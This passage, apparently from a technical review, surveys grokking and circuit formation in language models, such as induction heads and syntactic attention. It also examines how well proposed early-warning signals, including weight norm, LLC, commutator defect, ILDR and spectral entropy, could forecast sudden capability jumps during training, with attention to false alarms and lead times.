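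A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, because it has to store every example, but a generalising circuit does not. In an invented example, the generalising circuit always needs a sum of squared weights of 500. The memorising circuit needs less than that for 2,000 examples (400) and more for 4,000 (700). Varma and colleagues define the critical dataset size as the size at which the two sums are equal. Above it, grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is also slower to learn, because the network then memorises first and switches later.

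They tested the first part of this by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data for the generalising circuit to dominate. To reach the same confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the generalising networks did not.

The theory also predicted that a network could later stop generalising. Varma and colleagues took networks that had generalised and continued training them on a smaller part of the data. When this subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the full task collapsed, an effect they call "ungrokking". The threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. A monitor for a long training run would therefore have to account for changes in the data, since these can alter which circuit training favours.

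The theory predicts which circuit should eventually dominate, but gives no formula for when. Varma and colleagues could not explain why the waiting time rises steeply on smaller datasets, or why generalising circuits develop slowly. They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above the estimated critical size. At least six ended with middling accuracy, and many others stayed at that level for millions of epochs or went through several plateaus before generalising fully. Even a correct alarm could not have given a useful date for full generalisation in such runs.

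Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation either, because Power and colleagues did not use it in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary training has a similar but weaker effect.

The delay between memorising and generalising also depends on scarce data. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised immediately. Barez and colleagues note that large language models are trained with different amounts of data, weight decay and numbers of passes from those in grokking experiments, and that no study has shown the numerical results to carry over. The parity networks are more relevant in this respect because they saw fresh examples at every step in the main experiments, and most still had a long flat stretch during which they made hidden progress.

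### What sets the delay

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already linked grokking to the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared weights. When they plotted loss against the norm, the training curve was typically L-shaped and the test curve U-shaped. Networks with large weights can fit the training data, but only those with intermediate weights also do well on new data. A network whose weights are too large will therefore memorise first and generalise after its weights have shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks.

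If grokking always happened at the same weight norm, a developer could mark that norm on a chart and watch the run approach it. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found something close to this in a small network without attention. For addition modulo 59, the norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of pairs used for training rose from 30% to 65%. In another set of runs, a tenfold range of learning rates changed the time to grokking sevenfold but the norm by less than 1%. However, stronger weight decay lowered the norm at grokking and larger moduli raised it, so a developer would have to adjust the threshold for the task and the training settings.

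*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, from the same group, offers a formula for the wait after memorisation. The wait should be proportional to log(V₁/V₂)/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, V₁ is the squared norm when the network has memorised its data and V₂ is the squared norm at which it generalises. A developer who knew V₂ from earlier runs could make a forecast as soon as memorisation was complete. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a test with ten seeds at each of eight strengths of weight decay, using modulus 97. Five of the eight are enough to show the pattern:

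| Weight decay λ | Runs that grokked | Average step of grokking | Squared norm at memorisation | Squared norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

The formula has the right general shape where grokking is reliable, but it is too inaccurate for precise forecasts. A developer who calibrated it on the runs with weight decay 0.1 would overestimate the wait before the jump at weight decay 1 by about 44%.

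The other rows show how a simple norm chart could fail. At weight decay 0.01, the squared norm fell by about a fifth and no run grokked, so an alarm triggered by any sustained fall could have been false. At weight decay 2, three runs grokked although the average squared norm hardly changed. An alarm limit of 266, taken from the runs at weight decay 1, would probably have missed those three. It would also have produced false alarms at weight decay 5, where the squared norm ended below the limit but no network generalised.

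Truong and colleagues then tested whether the network has to reach a particular norm at all. Starting after memorisation, they rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at grokking. They used 16 seeds for each setting. At a learning rate of 0.001, the median times were:

| Held norm, relative to the usual value | Steps to grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
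| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at all of these norms. Up to about 1.25 times the usual value, the wait grew exponentially, slightly more than doubling for every 10% increase in the norm. The norm therefore affected the speed of grokking, but the network did not have to reach a particular norm to generalise. A chart with an alarm line at the usual norm would have missed every jump in the last two rows, because the norm never fell to that line.

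This experiment also shows how easily researchers could mislabel a run as negative by ending it too early. At the highest norm, none of the 16 networks had generalised by step 20,000, but at least 12 had by step 30,000. If the experiment had ended at step 20,000, an alarm in any of those runs would have counted as false, even if the monitor had correctly detected a circuit that was still forming.

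The weight norm was less useful in a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network so that changing the size of many of the weights has little effect on the output. In that network, the total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% as the amount of training data changed. Only the norm of the final output weights stayed nearly constant, and holding it above its usual value delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. Most current language models contain similar normalisation layers, so their total weight norm would be a poor warning signal even for a jump that resembled grokking.

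## Circuits that form before a skill appears in language models

A language model learns many skills at once, unlike the networks trained only on modular addition, so a monitor has to isolate the circuit behind a particular skill. The best-studied example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then other material, then A again. A model with an induction head will tend to predict B. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers:

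1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. B's position now also holds the information that A came before it.
2. When the model reaches the second A, the induction head, in a later layer, searches for positions that hold A as the preceding token. It finds B's position and attends to it.
3. The induction head then raises the probability of B.

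The rule works for any pair of tokens, but it can also make predictions worse. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The model got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" in the earlier text.

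To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of n tokens twice in a row. For a token at position i in the second copy, the token that should come next is already at position i − n + 1. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays to that position:

score = (1/n) × Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed from i = n + 1 to 2n

Here a(i, j) is the share of the head's attention at position i that goes to position j. A perfect induction head scores 1. With n = 50, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some scored up to 0.98.

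This score is well suited to a control chart because it has the same meaning at every checkpoint and doesn't require a test set or the finished model. A developer could compute it for all heads and chart the highest value.

### The transition early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. At first the difference was less than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. In the smaller models, the change came at 1 to 3 billion tokens.

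Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change produced a visible bump in the training loss. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot build the two-step circuit, never developed the heads or much in-context learning.

Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the network to make induction heads easier to form. In a transformer, each position has a key, a list of numbers that a head uses to decide where to attend. The researchers replaced it with a "smeared key":

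new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The mixture gives every position information about the preceding token, so the network no longer needs a previous-token head. If induction heads cause the improvement, this change should let a one-layer model go through the transition and make a two-layer model go through it earlier than usual, and it did both.

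This is good causal evidence for small models, although smeared keys could also help other mechanisms that use the preceding token. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training also eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run such tests on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

The experiment provides less evidence about early warning. The heads and the ability improved during the same period, but the researchers saved checkpoints of the larger models only each time the number of training steps doubled, so they could easily have missed a gap between the two improvements.

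### A forecast from batch size and context size

A developer can estimate when induction heads will form before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, analysed 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the batch size B, the number of sequences in each update, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. In each run, they located the point where the highest prefix-matching score began its steep rise. The number of updates before that point was approximately:

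U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), where T = e^13.26, or about 574,000

For a batch of 16 sequences and a context of 1,024 tokens, the divisor is 2.79 × 73.5, or about 205. That gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Pythia's batch of 1,024 sequences and context of 2,048 tokens give about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Model size had no significant effect (p = 0.966). The uncertainty still allows for a modest effect, in which a model ten times larger could form the heads about a quarter earlier or a third later.

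A high correlation across such a wide range of settings can hide sizeable errors. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three seeds each, and the averages show how far off the formula can be:

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
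| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The largest error is at the longest context. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that long contexts eventually delay induction heads because the right token becomes harder to find. The small models in Olsson and colleagues' study fit this explanation. For their context of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update, the formula predicts induction heads at about 0.4 billion tokens, but the transition came at 1 to 3 billion. However, the learning rate in those runs rose until 1.5 billion tokens, which may also have delayed the heads.

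Aoyama and colleagues fitted similar formulas to the model's behaviour on repeated random text. One used the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly. Another used the rank of the correct token among all possible tokens, which can improve long before that token reaches first place. Their fitted values give these approximate starting points:

| What begins to change | Batch 16, context 1,024 | Pythia's settings |
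|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | 2,800 updates | 390 updates |
| Average rank of the correct token | 3,300 updates | 310 updates |
| Share of correct predictions | 8,900 updates | 440 updates |

With the small batch, the internal signal appears to change about 6,000 updates before accuracy does. Most of that gap disappears when the behavioural test uses rank instead of accuracy. With Pythia's settings, the differences are too small for such rough formulas to show which changes first. A developer should therefore compare an internal signal with the smoothest available behavioural score before concluding that the signal gives an early warning.

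The formula seems to conflict with Baherwani and colleagues' results, in which larger Pythia models acquired simple skills earlier on average and the timing varied widely between seeds. Timing varied less in Aoyama and colleagues' repeated runs, where the standard deviation between seeds was only about 2 to 16%. One likely reason is that repeated pairs of tokens are common in ordinary text, so every run includes many chances to learn to continue them. Chance should matter more for a skill that few passages exercise.

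The two studies also measured different things. A prefix-matching score rises as soon as one head starts matching repeated text, whereas Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the model ranked the correct token first on a particular prompt, which took several heads. An induction head could form on schedule but contribute to a particular skill only much later. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether other abrupt changes are also independent of model size.

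### Syntactic attention before grammar

Evidence that one change precedes another is clearer in BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained it with three random seeds and studied attention heads that attend from a word to its grammatical relatives, such as from a noun to the adjective describing it. The internal signal was the share of words in 1,000 newspaper articles for which these heads picked out the correct relative. They tested behaviour with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

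In all three runs, syntactic attention appeared abruptly at the start of a steep drop in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The BLiMP score began to rise later in the same drop, so the gap between the two events was shorter than the drop itself. The order was the same with continuous scores.

A live monitor would have had less warning than the gap suggests. Chen and colleagues defined each onset as the point where the slope increased most from the stretch before it to the stretch after it. If each stretch is 5,000 steps long, a monitor using this definition cannot confirm an onset until at least 5,000 steps later.

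To test whether grammar depended on this attention pattern, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded it. These were the results after 100,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention | BLiMP score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.74 | 1.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 0.67 | 2.02 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 0.74 | 2.39 |

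Suppressing the attention pattern prevented the sharp improvement in grammar, so the pattern seems to contribute to it. But the suppressed models still scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and encouraging the pattern did not improve the score. Seeds with stronger syntactic attention did not have better grammar either. The appearance of the pattern may be a useful warning, but its strength would poorly predict how good the model will become.

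### Recall circuits during a plateau

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found an internal change that continued throughout a period of flat performance. They trained a 44-million-parameter model on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, university, employer and three other facts. They tested it on new wordings, so it could not succeed by memorising sentences.

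The model quickly learned which answers were common overall. Its loss then stayed flat, at the level of a model that has no information about any individual, before the model started to learn who had which attributes. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at different stages of training to see what was changing during the plateau. They then trained new models from scratch, replacing their attention patterns with a saved set. The later in the plateau the patterns came from, the faster the new model learned. A new model given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau.

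The useful attention patterns therefore developed over most of the plateau, which Baherwani and colleagues could not have seen by comparing adjacent checkpoints. The attention given to a person's name when the model is about to state a fact rose throughout the plateau, and is a simpler signal that a developer could chart during the run.

The signal would need careful interpretation because it fell at first, as the model concentrated on the type of fact and neglected the name. Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse for learning than those of an untrained network. The timing also depended on the data. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, up to a point, so a chart calibrated on one data mixture could give the wrong timing on another.

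### Attention circuits in three larger models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined public checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its attention to the correct position was at least 50 times what an even spread would give. Each model had at least three such heads by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, the last being OLMoE's first public checkpoint. All three points fall within about the first 2% of training.

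Xu also measured the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies across 2,000 test sequences. In the strongest induction head in Pythia, it rose well before the attention pattern appeared:

| Tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Attention to the correct position, relative to an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
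| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |

The length of the lead is uncertain because the checkpoints are widely spaced. The head crossed the threshold of 50 between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens, so the participation ratio led by at least half a billion tokens and at most about six billion. The lead was one or two checkpoints in the ten induction heads that Xu sampled across the three models, and there was no lead for previous-token heads.

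Xu chose these ten heads because they belonged to the final circuit, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms. The participation ratio also rises in heads that later specialise in other things, so an alarm would not show which skill was coming. Each model had only one training run.

The heads that make up the circuit also change. Of all the heads in either the set present when induction first appeared or the final set, only about a third were in both. One OLMoE head's induction attention fell from 156 times the level expected from evenly spread attention to about that level. Removing the head from the finished model still lowered accuracy on the induction test by 3.1 percentage points, a large loss given that the model scored only 4 to 5%. The head had switched to attending to earlier copies of the current token, another step in the same computation. A monitor that followed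 a fixed list of heads, or only one attention pattern, would gradually stop tracking the mechanism.

Much larger changes came later. In OLMo, the share of heads that were attention sinks, meaning they attend mainly to the first token of the text, jumped from 7% to 70% between the checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. A chart of general attention patterns could easily raise an alarm at this jump, but Xu does not connect it with any new skill.

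### Following features without choosing a circuit

All these measurements begin with a mechanism that someone already knows. A crosscoder offers a way to search more widely. It is a separate network that learns to describe the internal activity of several checkpoints using one shared list of features, such as "plural noun". Only a few features are active at a time. Each has its own set of output weights for every checkpoint, and the overall size of those weights shows how strongly the feature contributes there. For two checkpoints, researchers compute:

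relative strength = size in later checkpoint / (size in earlier checkpoint + size in later checkpoint)

A value near 0 means that the feature has disappeared, 0.5 that both checkpoints have it equally, and 1 that it is new.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM. They also estimated how much each checkpoint's preference for the grammatical answer depended on each feature. When they compared Pythia at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, they found a feature that responded to plural nouns for people, such as "students". Of its total effect across the three checkpoints, 2% was at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion, so it became important for grammar between 1 and 4 billion tokens.

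A crosscoder can make a feature look new when it has only grown stronger. Training penalises large output weights, so leaving out a weak feature can give a lower loss than including it. If a single feature should contribute an amount s to a checkpoint's activity and the crosscoder gives it a contribution r, the loss in Bayazit and colleagues' formula is (s − r)² + r. This is lowest at r = s − 0.5, or at zero if s is below 0.5. A feature that grew gradually from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore appear to go from 0 to 0.1, giving it a relative strength of 1, as if it were new.

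Another false positive can arise when the network changes how it represents a concept. The crosscoder may then use one feature for the old version and another for the new, so that one concept seems to vanish and another seems to appear. Checking each feature's effect on a task helps filter out irrelevant features, but it requires a test of the skill, which loses some of the advantage of an open search.

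Bayazit and colleagues used the method to explain changes after the fact. They chose checkpoints around known jumps in performance and always included the final model. A live monitor would have to train a new crosscoder for each new set of checkpoints, and Bayazit and colleagues trained each of theirs on 400 million tokens of text.

### What a usable precursor needs

A precursor must be necessary for the skill, or the monitor will miss models that acquire the skill in another way. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, BERT developed an alternative strategy, which appeared as a separate drop in the loss at around step 6,000. They argue that removing a component from a finished model is weak evidence that the skill requires it, because the network may have come to rely on a component it could have learned to do without. Blocking the component during training is a better test,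 but it requires at least one extra training run.

The precursor must also form well before the best behavioural score changes, so that some lead time remains after the detection delay.

Finally, the circuit should have little other use. Olsson and colleagues found an induction head in their largest model that also helped translate between English, French and German. Induction heads formed in every model they studied that had more than one layer. Even if hacking turned out to require induction heads, their appearance would be useless as a warning, because the alarm would sound in every run.

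## Warning signals that need no known circuit

Nobody has worked out the circuit for breaking into computer systems, or for most other abilities that developers would want to know about in advance. A monitor for these abilities needs a signal that changes when a neural network reorganises, whatever mechanism is forming. Researchers have proposed several such signals and tested most of them on grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising, because repeating it in small networks takes little compute.

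### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists also try to anticipate sudden changes in systems they can't fully model, such as a clear lake turning murky. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that many kinds of system recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down.

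The simplest model of it is a first-order autoregressive process, in which each reading depends on the one before:

x at step t + 1 = φ × (x at step t) + a random shock

Here x is the distance from equilibrium, and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. The correlation between neighbouring readings, called the autocorrelation, is also φ. If the shocks have variance σ², the variance V of the readings must satisfy V = φ²V + σ², so V = σ²/(1 − φ²). Near a tipping point, the forces that restore equilibrium weaken, φ approaches 1, and both the autocorrelation and the variance rise:

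| φ | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance of the readings (σ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Some transitions give no such sign. A large shock can push a system out of a stable state that has not weakened. Conditions can also change so quickly that the system tips before the slower recovery shows in the readings.

False alarms are also a problem, because φ is hard to estimate. Its standard error from n readings is about √((1 − φ²)/n). If a monitor compares two windows of 100 readings, a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 is only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Boettiger and Hastings found in *Quantifying limits to detection of early warning for critical transitions* (2012) that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*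 (2012), they found that the usual statistics gave more false positives when they looked only at simulated systems that had tipped purely by chance. Researchers who study only training runs that contain a jump risk the same mistake.

Lowering the learning rate during training, which developers routinely do, can also cause false alarms. For a single weight near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, each step with learning rate η leaves a share 1 − ηh of any disturbance, so the autocorrelation φ is 1 − ηh. If ηh starts at 0.1, a tenfold cut in the learning rate raises φ from 0.9 to 0.99 with no tipping point nearby. The variance falls about tenfold, because smaller steps also make smaller shocks. A monitor could avoid this false alarm by requiring both autocorrelation and variance to rise.

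### The local learning coefficient

Another approach measures the shape of the loss around the current parameters. The loss is *degenerate* there if some changes to the parameters leave it the same. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks this degeneracy with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics.

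The LLC describes how quickly the region of nearly equal loss shrinks as the tolerance ε gets stricter. With one parameter w and a loss of w², the values of w with a loss below ε span a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the bottom is flatter and the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. A lower LLC means a more degenerate solution.

No one can measure that region directly in a network with millions of parameters. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint and take many small, noisy training steps, with a pull back towards the starting point. They then compute:

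estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss at the sampled points − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β, commonly set to 1/log n, controls how far the samples spread. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss gives an estimate of 72. The estimate depends on the size of the noisy steps and the strength of the pull, so a monitor would have to keep both fixed throughout the run.

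The LLC could change early if a new mechanism moves the network into a differently shaped region of the loss landscape before it affects behaviour much. Researchers used the rises, falls and flatter stretches of the LLC curve to divide the training of a small two-layer language model into stages. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow each other, then learned longer common phrases, then formed previous-token heads, and then induction heads. In small transformers trained on linear regression, the LLC fell during some stages even as the loss kept improving, so a chart would need both upper and lower limits.

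This is retrospective evidence, and *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* calls it preliminary. The stage boundaries come from finished curves, and a developer can recognise a flat stretch only after it has lasted a while. The LLC also covers the whole network, so a developer could not tell from a change in it which skill was forming.

### The commutator defect

If a network takes one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, it usually ends up with slightly different parameters than if it had taken the steps in the opposite order. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses this difference as a warning signal:

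commutator defect = distance between the two end points / (length of the A step × length of the B step)

The lengths of both steps are measured from the same starting parameters. If the loss surface has no curvature, the order of the two steps makes no difference and the defect is zero. Xu expects the defect to rise as curvature builds up around the memorised solution, before the network moves to one that generalises.

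The defect can also rise when the curvature stays the same. Suppose a network has one weight w, and its losses on the two batches are parabolas with minima at 0 and 0.1. The defect is then 0.1/(|w| × |w − 0.1|). It rises 45-fold, from 0.11 at w = 1 to 5 at w = 0.2, entirely because the gradients in the denominator shrink. Gradients also shrink when a network memorises its training data, whether or not it later generalises.

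Xu used two tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and tracking how deeply brackets were nested. Xu measured the defect every 100 to 500 steps, taking the median of five pairs of batches. The alarm sounded when the defect was above 20 and more than ten times the median of its first three measurements. Of the 27 runs that grokked, the alarm sounded 200 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 26 and never sounded in the other.

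Much of that lead depends on how Xu defined the event. For the main results, Xu required 98% accuracy in three consecutive tests. For three of the bracket runs, Xu also reports when accuracy first reached 95%. In those runs, the lead times were 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps by the stricter definition, but only 400, 1,200 and 800 by the looser one.

Interventions suggest that the defect is related to the mechanism of grokking. Adding noise that increased the defect made networks grok sooner on both tasks, though adding such noise had made no difference on modular arithmetic in Xu's earlier work. Suppressing the related part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks.

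#### A lead longer than the run

For the command task, Xu fitted a formula to the lead time, where t is the step at which the network groks:

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

The lead cannot be longer than t, since training starts at step 0. But the formula gives a lead longer than t when 0.149 × t^0.18 exceeds 1, which happens above about 39,200 steps. Xu's slowest run grokked at step 115,000. Its actual lead was 112,000 steps, but the formula gives about 139,600, which would put the alarm 24,600 steps before training began. A similar formula for the bracket task gives impossible leads above about 51,000 steps, and one of the runs on that task lasted longer than that.

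The fit is close because the alarm always came early. On the command task, it sounded between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. Subtracting a small, fairly constant number from t gives a result that correlates almost perfectly with t, so the close fit does not mean that the alarm contains information about t.

A developer could not use the formula to forecast the jump either. An alarm at step 1,400 would be consistent with grokking at about step 4,250 or about step 30,000. The alarm came at step 1,500 in two real runs with the same learning rate, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

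#### Too few negative runs

Xu reports "no false positives" among six control networks trained without weight decay, but this means only that none of them grokked. Xu does not report whether the defect rose above the alarm limit in any of them. It may well have, since Xu mentions that curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in earlier controls on modular arithmetic, and the alarm needs only a tenfold rise above the baseline.

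Six negative runs would be too few in any case to show that false alarms are rare. Even if none of them had raised an alarm, the true false-alarm rate per run could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate was below 5%, Xu would have needed 59 negative runs without an alarm.

### ILDR: how far apart the answers are

The Inter/Intra-class Distance Ratio, or ILDR, measures whether a network has started to sort questions by their answers. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, computes it from activity in the second-to-last layer on examples kept out of training:

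ILDR = average squared distance between the centres of different answer groups / average squared distance of examples from their own group's centre

Suppose the centres of two groups are 4 units apart and each example is 2 units from its group's centre. The ratio of the squared distances is 16/4 = 4. If the groups tighten until each example is 1 unit from its centre, the ratio rises to 16. The ratio could rise before accuracy does because the groups may separate before the output layer can make full use of the separation.

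Golwala set the alarm to trigger when ILDR passed 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. On multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came before the model reached 95% accuracy in all eight seeds, by an average of 950 steps with a standard deviation of 250. The weight norm crossed its own alarm limit about 450 steps after the model reached that accuracy, so it gave no warning. In a single run on a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the ILDR alarm came 14,800 steps early.

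The alarm no longer came early when training data were plentiful. With 40% of the examples, it came 500 steps after the event, and with 50% it came at the same step. Golwala argues that the internal and behavioural changes happen together in such runs, but the alarm had almost no chance of being early, because the networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100 and the rule did not allow an alarm before its baseline at step 3,000.

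ILDR can be computed without a known circuit, but it requires the correct answer to every held-out question. A developer with those answers could test the network directly. In three of five runs in another experiment, held-out accuracy had reached 32% to 37% by 200 steps after the alarm, compared with about 1% for guessing. An alarm based on held-out accuracy might have given a similar warning if its limit had been 10% instead of 95%.

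Golwala reports no false-alarm rate and has no runs that failed to grok without intervention. Two networks failed to grok after the alarm, but only because Golwala cut their learning rates when it sounded.

### Spectral entropy: how many directions matter

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, use the same layer but need no answers to compute their signal. They measure how evenly its activity varies across all d possible directions:

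spectral entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d

Here pₖ is the share of the total variance along direction k. The entropy is 1 if every direction has the same share and 0 if one direction has all of it. In their network, where d is 128, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 at grokking during training on modular addition, which is equivalent to going from about 44 equally strong directions to about 19. The wave-based circuit for modular addition uses only a few frequencies, so its formation should produce a drop like this.

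In all ten seeds, the entropy fell by more than 0.05 within five readings before the network grokked, with a mean lead of 1,020 steps. Truong and colleagues also propose a fixed threshold of 0.609, but this is the average entropy at grokking in the same ten runs. The runs grokked at entropies from 0.584 to 0.654, so an alarm set at 0.609 would have come too late for some of them.

The early-drop rule worked in only five of ten runs on the task with rearrangements of five objects. All ten runs grokked, but faster, at around step 4,400, and the rule's 1,000-step window was often too long.

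The clearest false alarm came from a simpler network without attention. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its accuracy on new questions stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues could tell it apart from a network that was about to generalise, but their check required knowing the modular-addition circuit, because it tested whether the network's activity matched that circuit's waves.

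They also fitted a curve that predicts the remaining time from the distance to the threshold. They report an average error of about 4%, but that figure is for forecasts made just before grokking. Their 95% interval for an individual run is about ±6,000 steps, while the average run grokked after 14,360 steps. They compare the curve to critical slowing down, but they fitted the entropy level, not its variance or autocorrelation.

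### A label-free measure of concept emergence

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, tries to detect when a network's activity first becomes suitable for sorting into groups, without using any labels. A separate probe describes the activity as a set of equally wide, round clusters. Its precision β is 1 divided by the variance of a cluster, so β rises as the clusters get narrower. At first, all the clusters have the same centre. Yang shows that this arrangement becomes unstable when β exceeds a critical value:

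critical β = 1 / (variance of the activity in its most variable direction)

For example, if the largest variance is 4, the critical value is 0.25. Once β is above 0.25, the cluster centres tend to move apart. The warning signal is β divided by its critical value, so it passes 1 when β passes 0.25.

Yang tested the signal on 15 runs of modular addition. In every run it crossed the threshold between steps 34 and 60, before the network had memorised its training data. Twelve of the runs later generalised, after an average of 1,250 to 38,150 steps depending on the settings. The other three had no weight decay and did not generalise within 50,000 steps, so treating the crossing as an alarm would have produced a false alarm in all three.

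A higher threshold would not have helped, because the ratio ended up higher on average in those three runs than in the others. Yang argues that the crossing makes generalisation possible and that weight decay then determines how long generalisation takes. In a wider set of runs, the average wait rose from 8,900 steps to about 147,000 as weight decay fell from 1 to 0.1. That relationship is useful, but a developer knows the weight decay before training starts and does not need a monitor to measure it.

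The signal looked more useful in an image model trained without labels. When Yang changed either of two training settings, the ratio departed from its normal path at epoch 2, about eight epochs before the model's ability to group images departed from its own. One change eventually made the model worse and the other made it better, so the signal could show that a run differed from normal but not whether the model would improve. Yang ran each condition only once and chose the thresholds afterwards. Another label-free probe failed a test whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance.

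### A detector scored on its false alarms

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, give much fuller results, including false alarms, for a detector that looks for irregular change. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and defined the event as 99% accuracy on new questions. The detector works as follows:

1. Every two steps, record how much probability the network gives to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training questions, on a logarithmic scale.
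2. Summarise the 100 values by 19 numbers, from the value that 5% of them fall below to the value that 95% fall below.
3. Divide training into windows of 500 steps. In each one, fit a linear rule that predicts the next summary from recent ones.
4. Compute the residual, which is the size of the rule's errors relative to the size of the data.
5. Raise an alarm if the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows.

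The idea is that steady learning follows a simple rule for a while, and that the switch from memorising to generalising breaks this rule. The switch can be visible on the training questions even when the network already answers them all correctly, because its confidence in those answers may still change.

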